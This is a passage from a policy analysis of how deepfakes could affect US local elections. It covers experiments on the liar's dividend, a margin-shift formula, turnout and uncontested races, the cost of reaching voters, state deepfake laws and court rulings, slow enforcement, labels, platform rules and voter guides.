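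Candidates probably find it hardest to reply to a false claim in places too big for door-knocking and too small to interest television stations. Many counties and suburban legislative districts fit that description. In a village, the candidate may be able to speak to most voters in person.

### Denying a genuine recording

Politicians can also benefit from falsely dismissing real evidence as fake, which the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether this benefit exists, and published the results in the American Political Science Review in 2025. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw a response attributed to the politician, while others saw no response.

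When participants read about the scandal, the politician kept more support by falsely calling the story misinformation than by apologising or staying silent. This worked whether the politician said that nobody knows what to believe any more or accused opponents of a smear. When participants watched a video, saying that nobody knows what to believe didn't help, and there was only some evidence that accusing opponents did.

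Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a different result for video. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state legislators slurring a speech: Dade Phelan, then speaker of the Texas House, or Robin Comey, a representative in Connecticut. Participants were to imagine that they had found the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a statement falsely calling the clip a deepfake. The ratings are on seven-point scales:

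| Politician and response | Leadership ability | Belief that the video was manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan, apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Phelan, deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Comey, apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |
| Comey, deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |

The politician's leadership rating was more than a point higher when he lied that the video was manipulated than when he apologised. But the experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing, so part of the gap may come from the harm done by apologising, since an apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation. Grohmann and colleagues also estimate that participants' belief that the video was manipulated explains only about a sixth of the gap.

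The two legislators were unknown to the participants, whereas about half of the videos in Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's study were somewhat familiar to its participants. Voters may therefore more readily believe a false denial from an obscure politician, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show this. They used different scandals and compared the lie with different responses. The German participants were also judging slurred speech in a foreign language and couldn't vote for either politician.

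Whether a local official can get away with a false denial probably depends more on what other evidence exists than on how famous the official is. Several cameras usually record a president's speech, but only one phone might record a council member taking money in a car park, and no reporter may have time to look for a second witness. The false story about Nafisa Fai's upside-down flag collapsed within a day because other pictures of the event existed. If there had been only one clip, the argument might have lasted until the election.

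The lack of checking can also hurt honest candidates. Suppose voters think there is an 80% chance that a damaging clip is genuine, and that 90% of politicians would deny a fake. If reporters are likely to expose a liar, perhaps only 10% would deny a genuine clip, and by Bayes' rule a denial lowers the chance that the clip is genuine to 31%. If nobody checks, perhaps half would deny a genuine clip, and a denial lowers the chance only to 69%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the school board candidate's denial is less convincing in a town where any politician could lie about a recording without being exposed.

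## Could one fake change the result of a local election?

A fake changes the result only if it shifts the vote by more than the winner's margin, so it can humiliate a candidate without changing who wins. Its effect on the result depends on how many voters see it, how many of them switch candidates and how close the race already was.

### The condition for changing a result

Suppose that a share *r* of voters see a fake of the leading candidate, and a net share *p* of those viewers switch to the opponent. "Net" means that *p* counts the people who abandon the candidate, minus any who rally round because the fake disgusts them. If *N* people vote, *rpN* of them switch. Each switch takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the opponent, so the gap shrinks by two votes. The margin therefore moves by 2*rpN* votes, or 2*rp* as a share of all votes. The leader loses only if

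2*rp* > *m*

where *m* is the margin the leader would have had without the fake. A viewer who leaves the race blank instead of switching costs the leader one vote rather than two, so a fake that only discourages people has about half the effect.

These two cases are illustrations, with invented numbers:

| | Town election | US Senate election |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 10,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Voters who see the fake | 30%, or 3,000 | 5%, or 200,000 |
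| Viewers who switch | 3%, or 90 | 0.5%, or 1,000 |
| Change in the margin, in votes | 180 | 2,000 |
| Change in the margin, in percentage points | 1.8 | 0.05 |

In the town, a candidate with a 2-point lead would win by 5,100 votes to 4,900 without the fake. The same candidate would still win after the fake, by 5,010 to 4,990, but a candidate with a 1.5-point lead would lose.

Suppose that a correction reaches half of the 3,000 viewers before they vote, and that everyone who sees the correction disregards the fake. Only 45 people then switch, so the margin moves by 90 votes, or 0.9 points. If half of those who see the correction ignore it, the margin moves by 135 votes, or 1.35 points. A good correction could therefore save a candidate leading by 1.5 points, while a candidate leading by 5 points would have won without one.

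The fake in the town moves the margin 36 times as far, in percentage points, as the one in the Senate race, because six times the share of voters see it and six times the share of viewers switch. The town's small size doesn't contribute to the difference, since the size of the electorate cancels out of the formula. With the town's values of *r* and *p*, the Senate fake would also move the margin by 1.8 points, which is 72,000 votes.

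Flipping a smaller race takes fewer switched votes, but there are also fewer voters to switch. Small races are therefore easier to flip only if a large share of voters is easier to reach, viewers are easier to persuade, or the margins are closer. Berman and Stein point out that one or two votes can decide a local election, but that doesn't show that a fake is more likely to decide one.

A small margin in votes can make a local race look closer than it was. Christal Watson won the 2025 mayoral race in Kansas City, Kansas, by fewer than 2,000 votes, according to Axios' *KCK's low voter turnout made for a tight mayoral race* (2025), but she had 54% of the vote, a lead of about 8 points. A fake that reached 30% of voters would have had to change the votes of more than 13% of them to change the result.

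The next table gives the share of viewers who would have to switch for other margins:

| Margin without the fake | If 30% of voters see it | If 10% of voters see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.7% | 5% |
| 2 points | 3.3% | 10% |
| 5 points | 8.3% | 25% |
| 10 points | 16.7% | 50% |

The average down-ballot advertisement moved voting intentions by only one or two points in the tests that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, though a fake scandal might move them more. Reaching 30% of voters is also hard in a big city. People played the fake recording of Paul Vallas thousands of times, but hundreds of thousands of Chicagoans voted.

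### Turnout

Most registered voters skip most local elections. Hajnal and Green (2024), in *Big Cities*, looked at the latest mayoral election in each of the 50 largest American cities. Turnout among registered voters was 7.1% in Dallas. It averaged 26.2% in the cities that voted in odd-numbered years and 61.3% in those that voted on the day of the 2024 presidential election.

Elections without a mayoral race can attract even fewer people. Turnout in Connecticut's 2025 local elections was 35.9% statewide but below 5% in Hartford and Bridgeport, which were not electing a mayor, according to CT Examiner's *Connecticut Voter Turnout Climbs in Local Elections, But Cities Lag* (2025). Urban Affairs Review's *Local Democracy in America* describes research in which turnout in mayoral races was about 3.5 to 8 points lower in medium-sized cities than in the smallest towns.

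Low turnout raises the cost of reaching each actual voter, though the formula doesn't include it. If a quarter of registered voters take part, three out of four who receive a flyer won't vote. A forger can avoid much of this waste by using public voter records to see who usually votes in local elections.

Higher turnout could even make a fake more effective. Las Vegas had about 26,000 voters in its 2019 mayoral election and 244,000 in 2024, after moving it to the same day as the presidential election. Many of the additional voters presumably came only to vote for president.

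Early voting limits the effect of a last-minute fake. In North Carolina's October 2025 municipal elections, 42% of voters cast ballots in person before election day, according to the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *2025 Municipal Elections Turnout*. If the same share of voters in the invented town had already voted when the fake appeared, the fake would move the margin by about 1.0 point instead of 1.8.

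### Margins and ties

Local races are not clearly closer than famous ones. The table below shows average margins for several offices, from Ballotpedia's *School board incumbent margin of victory analysis, 2024*, and rough estimates of how many races finish within 3 points. The estimates for Congress use counts of close elections since 1976 from the Center for American Progress' *The Power of One Vote*.

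| Office | Average margin in 2024 (points) | Races with a margin under 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate | 16.9 | About 11% |
| US House | 27.3 | About 4% |
| State legislature | 27.3 | About 4% |
| School board, mostly in large districts | 14.7 | About 12% |

The last two percentages are less certain than the others because we have to estimate how many margins were below 3 points by assuming that margins were spread evenly between 0 and 10. Ballotpedia's *Margin of victory analysis for the 2024 state legislative elections* counts 803 seats that major-party candidates won by 10 points or less, about 14% of those up for election. For school boards, 171 of 421 incumbents were in races with margins below 10 points.

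The school board figures probably also exaggerate how close those races were. According to Ballotpedia's *How did school board incumbents fare in 2024* (2025), about 30% of the incumbents ran in races that filled several seats at once. If each voter can choose four candidates, a gap of 3% of the votes cast can equal 12% of the people voting. Matt Alexander won the last seat on San Francisco's board by 248 votes, which was 0.02% of the votes cast but about 0.06% of the roughly 412,000 people who voted for mayor the same day.

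Research on elections with parties suggests that small electorates are less competitive. *Demography and Democracy* (Gerring, Palmer and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 400,000 contests in 88 countries. The biggest party's share of the vote tended to be about 7 to 10 percentage points smaller in an electorate ten times as large.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If one town votes 75–25 for a party and another town of the same size votes 75–25 against it, both elections are lopsided, but an election covering both towns is a tie. Larger places also have more people able to mount a serious challenge. However, Gerring and colleagues left nonpartisan elections out of most of their analysis, so the pattern may not hold for most American councils and school boards, which are elected without party labels.

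Big cities can have close races too. The top two candidates for mayor of Aurora, Colorado, which has roughly 400,000 residents, finished 214 votes apart, according to Ballotpedia's *Five recent mayoral elections in America's largest cities*.

But exact ties are more common in small electorates, because each vote is a larger share of the total. In November 2026, Jennifer Lagner and Lisa Herrold each received 3,162 votes for a seat on the city commission of Atlantic Beach, Florida. Lagner won the seat in a best-of-three coin toss, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Florida Election Decided By Coin Toss After Candidates Tied Following Recounts* (2026). In November 2021, 18 local contests in Ohio ended in ties, including six on ballot measures.

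A fake that switched one voter would have decided the Atlantic Beach election. But almost anything that affects a few voters, such as a flat tyre on the way to the polls, can decide a race that close, and nobody can know beforehand which races those will be.

Ballotpedia's *Elections decided by 10 votes or fewer* (2025) lists 660 such elections since 2018, including 94 decided by a single vote. More than half of those 94 come from North Carolina's 2019 municipal elections, so the list probably misses many small towns elsewhere. Some of the electorates are tiny. In Bayboro, North Carolina, Kelvin Credle beat Vennie Himbry by 12 votes to 11. In a race that small, knocking on doors would be a more effective way to win votes than making a fake.

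### Races with only one candidate

In most American local elections, a fake can't change the winner because there is nobody else to vote for. Ballotpedia's *Analysis of uncontested elections, 2025* (2025) covers 38,477 elections through November of that year. In 68% of them, and in 69% of those for mayor, there were no more candidates than seats.

Illinois and Wisconsin account for almost half of these elections, and more than 80% of the races in each state were uncontested. Without them, the uncontested share would be about 55%. But the true share could also be higher than the published one. Ballotpedia's *Analysis of uncontested elections, 2026* explains that some states cancel uncontested elections, which makes them hard to count.

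Contested races are more common in larger places. The *American local government elections database*, by de Benedictis-Kessner, Lee and colleagues, covers cities, counties and school districts with at least 50,000 people from about 1989 to 2021. In these places, 80% of mayoral races and 89% of school board races were contested. Only 26% of elections for local prosecutor were contested, even though prosecutors have considerable power.

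Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz found in *High Turnover with Low Accountability* (2025) that nearly half of school board races across 16 states were uncontested. Incumbents who ran again won more than 80% of the time. Peetz Stephens reports in *Few School Board Races Are Competitive. Here's Why* (2025) that this rate was similar whether or not an area had robust local media.

A fake could still affect an uncontested race if it appeared before the deadline for candidates to register. If it persuaded the only challenger not to run, the incumbent would win without anyone casting a vote, and the formula would not include this effect.

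A fake could therefore probably change the winner most easily in cities, suburbs and school districts that are big enough to have contested races but too small to get much news coverage.

### The cost of reaching 30% of a town

Suppose a town has 20,000 addresses and 40,000 registered voters, 10,000 of whom vote in an election. A forger wants 3,000 of those 10,000 voters to see a fake.

Sending a flyer to every address on a delivery route costs 26 cents per flyer in postage, according to USPS's *Using Every Door Direct Mail*. On Facebook, public administration advertisers paid an average of about $22 per 1,000 views between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Superads' *Facebook Ads Insights Tool*. Superads sells advertising software and its figure covers many countries, but American campaigns have paid similar prices. The Markup's *How We Analyzed the Cost of Trump's and Biden's Campaign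 Ads* (2020) estimates that Facebook charged Joe Biden's campaign $25.52 per 1,000 views and Donald Trump's $23.09 in 2020.

| Method | Assumptions | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Post in local Facebook groups | Enough members see and share it | Nothing |
| Text likely voters | 6,000 texts at 4 cents each, half of them unread | $240 |
| Advertise on Facebook | 12,000 registered voters, five views each | $1,300 |
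| Mail flyers | 6,000 addresses, with printing at 15 cents each | $2,500 |

These are the costs of putting the fake in front of people, many of whom will scroll past it or throw it away. Even at twice the cost, one person could afford any of these methods.

The same Facebook campaign would cost about $220,000 in a state where 4 million people vote in a Senate election and turnout is 60%. Reaching each voter costs more in the town, about 44 cents instead of 18, because more of the people who see the advertisement don't vote. But a local race is easier to attack because the total cost is low enough for one person with a grudge to afford.

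### Who would make one

Rival campaigns and their supporters have the most obvious motive, and they produced most of the known local attacks. But if voters learn that a candidate's campaign made a deceptive video, some will switch to the victim, which lowers *p* or even makes it negative. A small town also has few suspects, and the rival has to keep living there. These risks may be one reason that Kat Wall's video and Rob Imhoff's billboards carried AI disclosures.

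A property developer might care more about one council seat than about control of the US Senate. Suppose a zoning change would add $2 million to the value of a developer's land, and the council is evenly divided on the change apart from one seat. If a $2,500 fake raised the chance of a supporter winning that seat by 5 percentage points, it would be worth $100,000 to the developer on average. However, the developer could instead pay for ordinary attack advertisements, which are legal and carry no risk of a scandal that would doom the zoning change.

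A resident who is furious about a school closure or a neighbour's building permit has no campaign to protect and may not think much about getting caught. AI has probably also changed the abilities of aggrieved residents more than those of any other group.

Foreign governments have less reason to care who sits on a town council, unless the town has a port, a military base or another asset that interests them. They might also attack local races to make people distrust elections, in which case changing the winner wouldn't matter. The known makers of the local fakes in Shreveport, Texas and Oregon were domestic political groups and campaigns. Nobody seems to have identified who cloned Vallas's voice.

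### Why not send an anonymous flyer?

A forger can spend about 41 cents per address to mail everybody a flyer accusing a candidate of taking bribes. The flyer requires no AI and reaches older voters who don't use Facebook. In the experiment about Elizabeth Warren, a written scandal was about as believable as a deepfake, so it is unclear whether a deepfake would change any result that a flyer wouldn't.

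Suppose a flyer reaches 30% of voters and switches 2% of those who see it, while a deepfake reaches the same share and switches 3%. By the formula, the flyer moves the margin by 1.2 points and the deepfake by 1.8. Using the deepfake instead of the flyer changes the winner only if the original margin was between those two figures. If the deepfake reached only 10% of voters, it would move the margin by 0.6 points, half as much as the flyer.

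A deepfake does have an advantage over a flyer, because a recording seems to prove the accusation. That may matter most for an unknown candidate, as Dan's experiment with an invented politician suggests. A crude edit can also look like proof, but a forger needs suitable footage for that and can make a voice clone say anything.

A clip can also spread without further work or expense. If 300 people see it and some forward it to friends, those friends may trust it more than something from an unknown sender. Flyers usually get thrown away, and printing and mailing them creates witnesses and receipts.

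AI helps a forger most when they have little money or skill, the accusation needs something that looks like proof, and local people are likely to share it. A well-funded group that already has a mailing list gains much less from AI.

### One town, many towns and a Senate seat

A changed result in one town matters less to the country than a changed Senate result, because a senator serves for six years and is one of only 100 people voting on federal laws and judges. But local governments spend nearly $2 trillion a year, according to Hajnal and Green, and make decisions about schools, policing and zoning. For someone whose child's school may close, the school board election could easily matter more than the Senate race.

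Small harms could also add up if one forger attacked many towns. The $220,000 for the Senate campaign would pay for the same Facebook advertising in about 165 of the invented towns. If each fake had a 5% chance of changing the winner, about eight results would change. AI makes attacking many towns more practical because it can help find recordings of each candidate and write a different script for every town.

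But the eight winners would sit on eight different councils, so the forger would not gain control of anything larger. State legislative seats are more useful, since a few can decide which party controls a chamber, though party labels make those voters harder to sway. An attack on 165 towns would also be harder to keep quiet than an attack on one, because the council races would become a national story once a reporter connected two of the fakes.

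## Do laws and platform rules protect local candidates?

Most American states now regulate deepfakes in election campaigns, and so do the largest platforms. But a local candidate can rarely use these rules to get a fake removed before people vote. Officials and courts usually take weeks to act, and many platform rules cover only paid advertisements or people with a large following.

### What the state laws require

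Ballotpedia counted 31 states that had enacted laws on election deepfakes by April 2026, according to KSL. The National Conference of State Legislatures counts 29 states with laws in effect. It lists California and Hawaii separately because courts have permanently blocked their laws, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*. Those two states probably explain the difference, though the lists may still differ by a state or so because Maryland's law dates from June.

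Of the 29 states that regulate political deepfakes, Minnesota, Texas and Maryland ban certain ones, and the other 26 allow them with a label. A Utah proposal in *Prohibiting AI Election Interference* (Balderree, 2026) has the usual parts of a ban. It defines a prohibited deepfake as AI-made media that a reasonable person would believe is real, that depicts someone without their consent, and that is intended to injure a candidate or influence an election. The proposal would make it illegal to distribute one knowingly or recklessly in the 45 days before an election.

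**Offices.** Many of the laws cover local candidates. Minnesota's definition of a candidate includes people running for town, county and school district offices.

Most of the laws apply only shortly before an election, often for the last 60 or 90 days. Texas's law covers only the last 30. A fake released earlier may have little effect on the vote, because a message in a low-profile race loses most of its effect within a week. But a fake released that early could still scare off a challenger before the registration deadline, and these laws wouldn't cover it.

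Colorado requires deepfake videos to carry a specific sentence saying that the content falsely appears to be authentic, in text about the same size as any other text in the video. Minnesota's deepfake ban has no written exception for labelled deepfakes, according to HLLI (2026), a legal group challenging the ban. However, a court has held that the ban doesn't cover a video labelled as a parody.

**Intent and exemptions.** Some states require proof that the distributor meant to deceive. Others require only that the distributor should have known the content was fabricated, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. The laws typically exempt news organisations, platforms and obvious satire. Many apply only to media intended to harm a candidate, as FiftyPlusOne points out, so they don't cover flattering fakes. Daniel Wong's video of invented supporters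 would probably fall outside most of these laws because it didn't attack anyone.

In Minnesota, prosecutors, the person shown in a fake and a candidate harmed by it can all ask a court for an order. Elsewhere, a candidate may have to complain to election officials and wait.

### What the courts have decided

California had the most ambitious laws. One banned deceptive election deepfakes, and another, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove those that users reported. Judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that X and several content creators had challenged AB 2655, and that Mendez found it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. He found that the deepfake ban violated the First Amendment's protection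 of free speech.

California and Hawaii are now trying broader rules. California requires disclosure of AI-generated images in general, and Hawaii has banned deepfakes in advertisements unless the subject consents.

Minnesota's ban has survived so far, but mainly for procedural reasons. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a labeled AI parody of Kamala Harris. Elon Musk shared it without saying it was a parody, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, shared Musk's post, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Kohls and Franson asked the courts to stop Minnesota from enforcing the ban.

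In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to block Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes while a lawsuit against it proceeds (*Kohls v. Ellison*, Colloton, 2026). The court held that Kohls could not sue because the law didn't cover his labelled parody. His co-plaintiff, Franson, had waited 16 months before asking for an emergency order, which undercut any claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court did not decide whether the ban is constitutional.

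The plaintiffs' lawyers at HLLI petitioned for a rehearing in March, objecting that the word "parody" was in the title of Kohls's post and not in the video itself. The placement also matters in practice, because a label outside the video disappears when someone downloads and reposts the clip.

X also challenged Minnesota's law and lost a ruling in December 2025 (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). The judge found the law was unlikely to harm X. According to FindLaw, users who spread a deepfake may face charges, but the platform does not.

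The ruling closest to a local race came from Montana, whose law on AI-generated political content applies in the last 60 days before an election, according to KPAX's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and the PAC Accountability in State Government wanted to use AI-generated advertisements in state legislative races. They feared prosecution because of complaints during the primary and the state campaign regulator's response.

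In September, about seven weeks before the election, Judge Susan Watters stopped Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against the plaintiffs' advertisements, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (2026). Candidates whom the plaintiff PAC attacked therefore lost the law's protection late in the campaign. The law required disclaimers on negative AI advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), so a state can't be sure that requiring labels instead of banning such advertisements will save a law in court.

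### Federal law

Congress has not passed a law on election deepfakes, and the best-known Senate proposal, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would cover only candidates for federal office. Before the midterms, House Democrats planned to push for a law in 2027 if they regained power, according to Axios. The Federal Election Commission also regulates only federal campaigns. In 2024 it declined to write new rules on AI and said that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate's campaign applies whatever technology the impostor uses.

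The Federal Communications Commission can do more for a local candidate. In February 2024 it ruled that AI voices in robocalls count as "artificial" under an existing law, according to *Deepfake Crackdowns*. The rule applies to calls about a school board as well as calls about the president. Callers generally need consent before they play an artificial voice to a mobile phone, and people who receive an illegal call can sue for $500. Someone who made illegal calls to 3,000 voters could in theory owe $1.5 million, but somebody would first have to identify the caller.

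The commission also proposed in 2024 making broadcasters disclose the use of AI in political ads. The proposal had not become a requirement by June 2026, when a law firm's guide, *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), noted that federal law did not yet regulate such ads.

The Take It Down Act protects all candidates against sexual deepfakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Advocates told Axios that platforms handle these requests inconsistently. The law doesn't cover non-sexual deepfakes, such as a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe.

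### A county race, three days before the vote

Suppose an anonymous account posts a deepfake of an unpaid candidate for county commission at 10 a.m. on the Saturday before a Tuesday election. The candidate has several options. The costs below are rough estimates, assuming a lawyer charges $350 an hour.

| Option | Approximate cost | Likely time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complain to election officials | Nothing | Weeks | Offices are closed until Monday |
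| Send a lawyer's letter | $700 for two hours | Same day | There is nobody to send it to |
| Ask for an emergency court order | $9,000 for 25 hours and a filing fee | A few days at best | A judge may refuse to restrict political speech |
| Identify the poster through a court | $5,000 more for another 15 hours | Weeks | The platform may give the poster time to object |

A volunteer lawyer could remove most of the cost of going to court, but not the delay. Even if a judge granted an order on Monday, it would bind the poster, who may ignore it, but not the other people who had shared the clip. Section 230 makes it difficult to get an order against the platform.

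States differ on whether their laws cover anonymous posters. Minnesota's law covers anyone who distributes a deepfake with the required knowledge and intent. But many state laws apply only to political campaigns, according to Reuters, so they don't cover angry residents, who have gained the most from cheap AI.

Lawyers' letters are more useful against a known opponent. Walker (2026) reports in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that candidates had begun to send them by October 2026. Her example comes from a congressional race in Wisconsin, and congressional campaigns are better able to pay for lawyers than local ones.

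### How long enforcement takes

Colorado's first properly timed complaint shows how slow the official process can be. In June 2026 the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, posted a video attacking a tax measure sponsored by Cathy Kipp, a state senator running for re-election. It showed an AI-generated version of Kipp as a grocery cashier who refuses to give a customer change. The video's only AI disclosure was a small joke about human cashiers.

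Colorado's law covers the 90 days before a general election, and Kipp complained on August 5, the first day of that period. *State Senator Tests Colorado’s ‘Deepfake Disclosure’ Law* (Wilson, 2026) reports that officials did not decide to investigate until August 19 and that the video was still online on August 24. *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (Focal News, 2026) reported the outcome on November 25, three weeks after the election. The hearing officer agreed that the disclosure was too small and too brief, but dismissed the complaint because the law exempts satire.

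At that pace, the county candidate who complained on Saturday would learn eleven days after the vote whether officials would investigate. Kipp's case may have been slower than most because it was the first and depended on what counts as satire, which the law doesn't define. Two other complaints were still waiting for a decision.

Maryland officials had received five complaints by early November and found one violation, an advertisement with the wrong election date, according to WCBM's *Maryland election officials report few AI deepfakes, but law has limits* (2026). The elections board can act only on false information about voting, voting rights or results. It passes complaints about other fakes to the state prosecutor, who won't discuss them.

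One Maryland case did involve a local race. A restaurant owned by Spencer Jones, a candidate in Anne Arundel County, posted an AI-altered newspaper front page that called him the incumbent. Jones said an advertising agency had used AI to sharpen a photograph of the real page and the software had invented the text. He apologised and posted a corrected version the next day. Unlike an anonymous forger, he had a business and a reputation in the town to protect.

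*Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick* (Freemon and Dial, 2026) reports that Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint against her opponent, Dan Patrick, over two AI attack ads. She filed it on September 22, six weeks before the election, when the state's 30-day deepfake ban did not yet apply.

Prosecutors can sometimes use older laws instead. New York police arrested Jonathan Rinaldi for forgery over his alleged fake endorsements, but the arrest came more than seven months after he lost his city council race.

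None of these cases is known to have led to an order that removed a fake of a local candidate before the vote. For earlier elections, Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes* found no apparent prosecutions under the state laws, which it called "largely symbolic".

The laws may still deter people, but this is hard to measure because there is no record of the fakes people decided not to make. Campaigns and PACs are easier to identify and fine than an anonymous resident, so they have more reason to label a fake or not make it. Maryland's penalties go up to five years in prison or a $5,000 fine. The developer in the earlier example, who stood to gain $100,000 on average from a fake, would fear prison much more than the fine.

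### Brazil's electoral courts

Brazil has a separate system of courts for elections, with local judges who handle municipal campaigns. In February 2024, its Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes in campaign material and required labels on other AI-made content. A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose their place on the ballot or, after winning, their office, a penalty that is much harder to budget for than a fine.

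Brazilian courts also work to short deadlines. In an ordinary complaint about campaign material, the accused has 48 hours to reply and the judge then has 24 hours to decide. If a candidate complained at 10 a.m. on Saturday, the decision would be due by 10 a.m. on Tuesday, when people in the county race would already be voting. But a judge can order a post's removal before hearing the other side, which makes the system fast enough to help.

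The ban did not prevent fakes in Brazil's 2024 municipal elections, as DFRLab's catalogue shows. Quick removal also makes mistakes more likely. An Oregon newsroom took a day to discover that a video of Nafisa Fai it had called a deepfake was real, and a judge with only a few hours to decide might have ordered the video removed. American courts are unlikely to allow a similar system because they are very reluctant to block political speech before a full hearing.

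### What labels do

Most state laws rely on labels, so it matters whether a labeled fake still changes people's opinion of the candidate. The evidence is mixed, partly because the studies measure different things.

*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* tested how well 204 people, with an average age under 22, remembered whether short clips of Joe Biden had been labelled as real or deepfake. Participants correctly remembered fake statements as fake 93.8% of the time and real ones as real 84.2% of the time, which means they misremembered about one real statement in six as fake. People can evidently remember a clear label, at least when researchers put one under every clip, but a clip may still influence someone who remembers that it is fake.

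In more recent research, the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to a mix of real and fake videos. Viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers, but trusted those videos less and were generally less receptive to the message, according to FiftyPlusOne, which doesn't give the size of the effects.

Daniel Schiff, however, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers don't prevent false ads from persuading voters. Both findings can be true because a label may reduce the damage without eliminating it. The fakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, for example, did some damage even though viewers found them hard to believe.

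Even a partial effect could matter in a close race. In the earlier example of a town election, a label that halved the number of viewers who switch would help as much as a correction that reached half of them. A label also has an advantage over a newspaper's correction because everyone who sees the fake can see the label at the same time.

Viewers need help identifying deepfakes. In the Utah Valley University experiment with the fictional ballot measure, almost 60% of people who watched a deepfake thought it was real, while only half of those who watched a real video did, according to KSL. But somebody who wants to deceive voters won't add a label, and a video without one may seem more trustworthy once people expect fakes to be labelled. Labelling laws are therefore better suited to an opponent's exaggerated advertisement than to an anonymous forgery.

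### Platform rules

Platforms could act faster than courts, but the protection they offer a local candidate depends on the kind of fake and where it appears.

| Protection | Can a town council candidate benefit? | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI disclosure rule for political advertisements | Yes | Immediate, if the advertiser is honest |
| Google's AI disclosure rule for election advertisements | Not under its 2025 US definition | Does not apply |
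| YouTube's privacy complaint for AI likenesses | Yes | The uploader may get 48 hours to respond |
| YouTube's likeness detection | Only with a large enough channel, under the launch rules | Automatic search, followed by a review |
| Removal of sexual deepfakes under the Take It Down Act | Yes | 48 hours |

Since 2024, Meta has required political advertisers on Facebook and Instagram to disclose realistic AI-made depictions of real people. Google has a similar rule, but in 2025 its definition of a US election ad covered federal and state offices, not town or county ones. Neither rule applies to unpaid posts, such as those in a Facebook group.

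Reuters reports that Meta and X label certain AI-generated posts. Meta's labels depend largely on users' disclosures and on hidden markers that AI tools add to files. A forger can often remove a marker by taking a screenshot or re-recording the clip. Since 2024, Meta has generally labelled AI-made videos rather than removing them, unless they break another rule, such as its ban on false information about when or how to vote. A local election office therefore has a better chance of quick help against a cloned voice announcing the wrong voting date than a candidate has against a fake that shows them insulting voters.

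Meta doesn't commit to a deadline for reviewing an ordinary report. California's AB 2655 would have given large platforms 72 hours to remove a deepfake after a report, but in the county race even that deadline would have fallen on Tuesday morning, after the polls opened.

Anyone can ask YouTube to remove an AI-made video that imitates their face or voice. YouTube considers whether the video is parody and whether it shows a public figure, and it may give the uploader 48 hours to act before it reviews the complaint. A complaint filed on Saturday morning could leave YouTube about one day to decide before a Tuesday election.

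Candidates must find a fake video before they can ask for its removal. YouTube's likeness detection, launched in October 2025, searches new videos for a person's face and lets that person request removal. To enrol, users had to supply identification and a short video of themselves. At launch, the tool was open only to members of YouTube's Partner Program, who need at least 500 subscribers and thousands of hours of viewing, which few town council candidates have. It also looked only for faces, so it would have missed a cloned voice, the kind of fake that needs the least material from the candidate.

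## What could reach local voters before they vote?

A school board candidate who can't get a fake removed before election day may still limit the damage. Voters can get good information before the fake appears, or a response soon after. The table compares six ways to reach them, with rough costs for a small county with 20,000 addresses, 40,000 registered voters and a turnout of 10,000.

| Measure | Whom it reaches in an obscure race | Fast enough? | Rough cost | Evidence |
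|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailed voter guide | Nearly every household | Yes, it arrives before the fake | $10,200 | Indirect |
| Advance warnings | People who follow officials or local news | Yes, if somebody predicts the fake | Staff time | Good in experiments, unclear outside them |
| Candidate preparation | The candidate's own contacts | Yes, within hours | Almost nothing | Untested as a whole |
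| Shared checking desk | The audience of whoever publishes its findings | Often | $3,200 a year | Detectors miss many fakes |
| Extra local reporter | The outlet's audience | Usually | $70,000 a year | Closures do harm, but new outlets are little studied |
| Official detection system | The candidate, who must then tell voters | Three-hour target | Too much for one county | One pilot |

### Voter guides

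Oregon and Washington mail voters an official pamphlet in which candidates describe themselves and their plans. California counties send similar statements for local offices, though candidates often have to pay for the space. In a race that no reporter covers, this may be all that most voters read about the candidates. Sending a guide to every address in the small county would cost $10,200, at 26 cents each for postage and 25 cents for printing.

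In the updating model, reading a guide makes voters surer of their opinion before an attack arrives. A voter who would have moved halfway towards the rating the attack implies moves only a third of the way after reading a guide that is as informative as the attack. But no experiment seems to have tested whether people who have read a guide are less affected by a fake.

Experiments on whether informing voters changes their votes have been discouraging. A team led by the political scientist Thad Dunning coordinated seven field experiments in six countries that gave voters nonpartisan information about politicians' performance. The pooled results, published in 2019, showed no overall effect on how people voted. That doesn't rule out the benefit in the model, because a guide could make people surer of an opinion without changing it.

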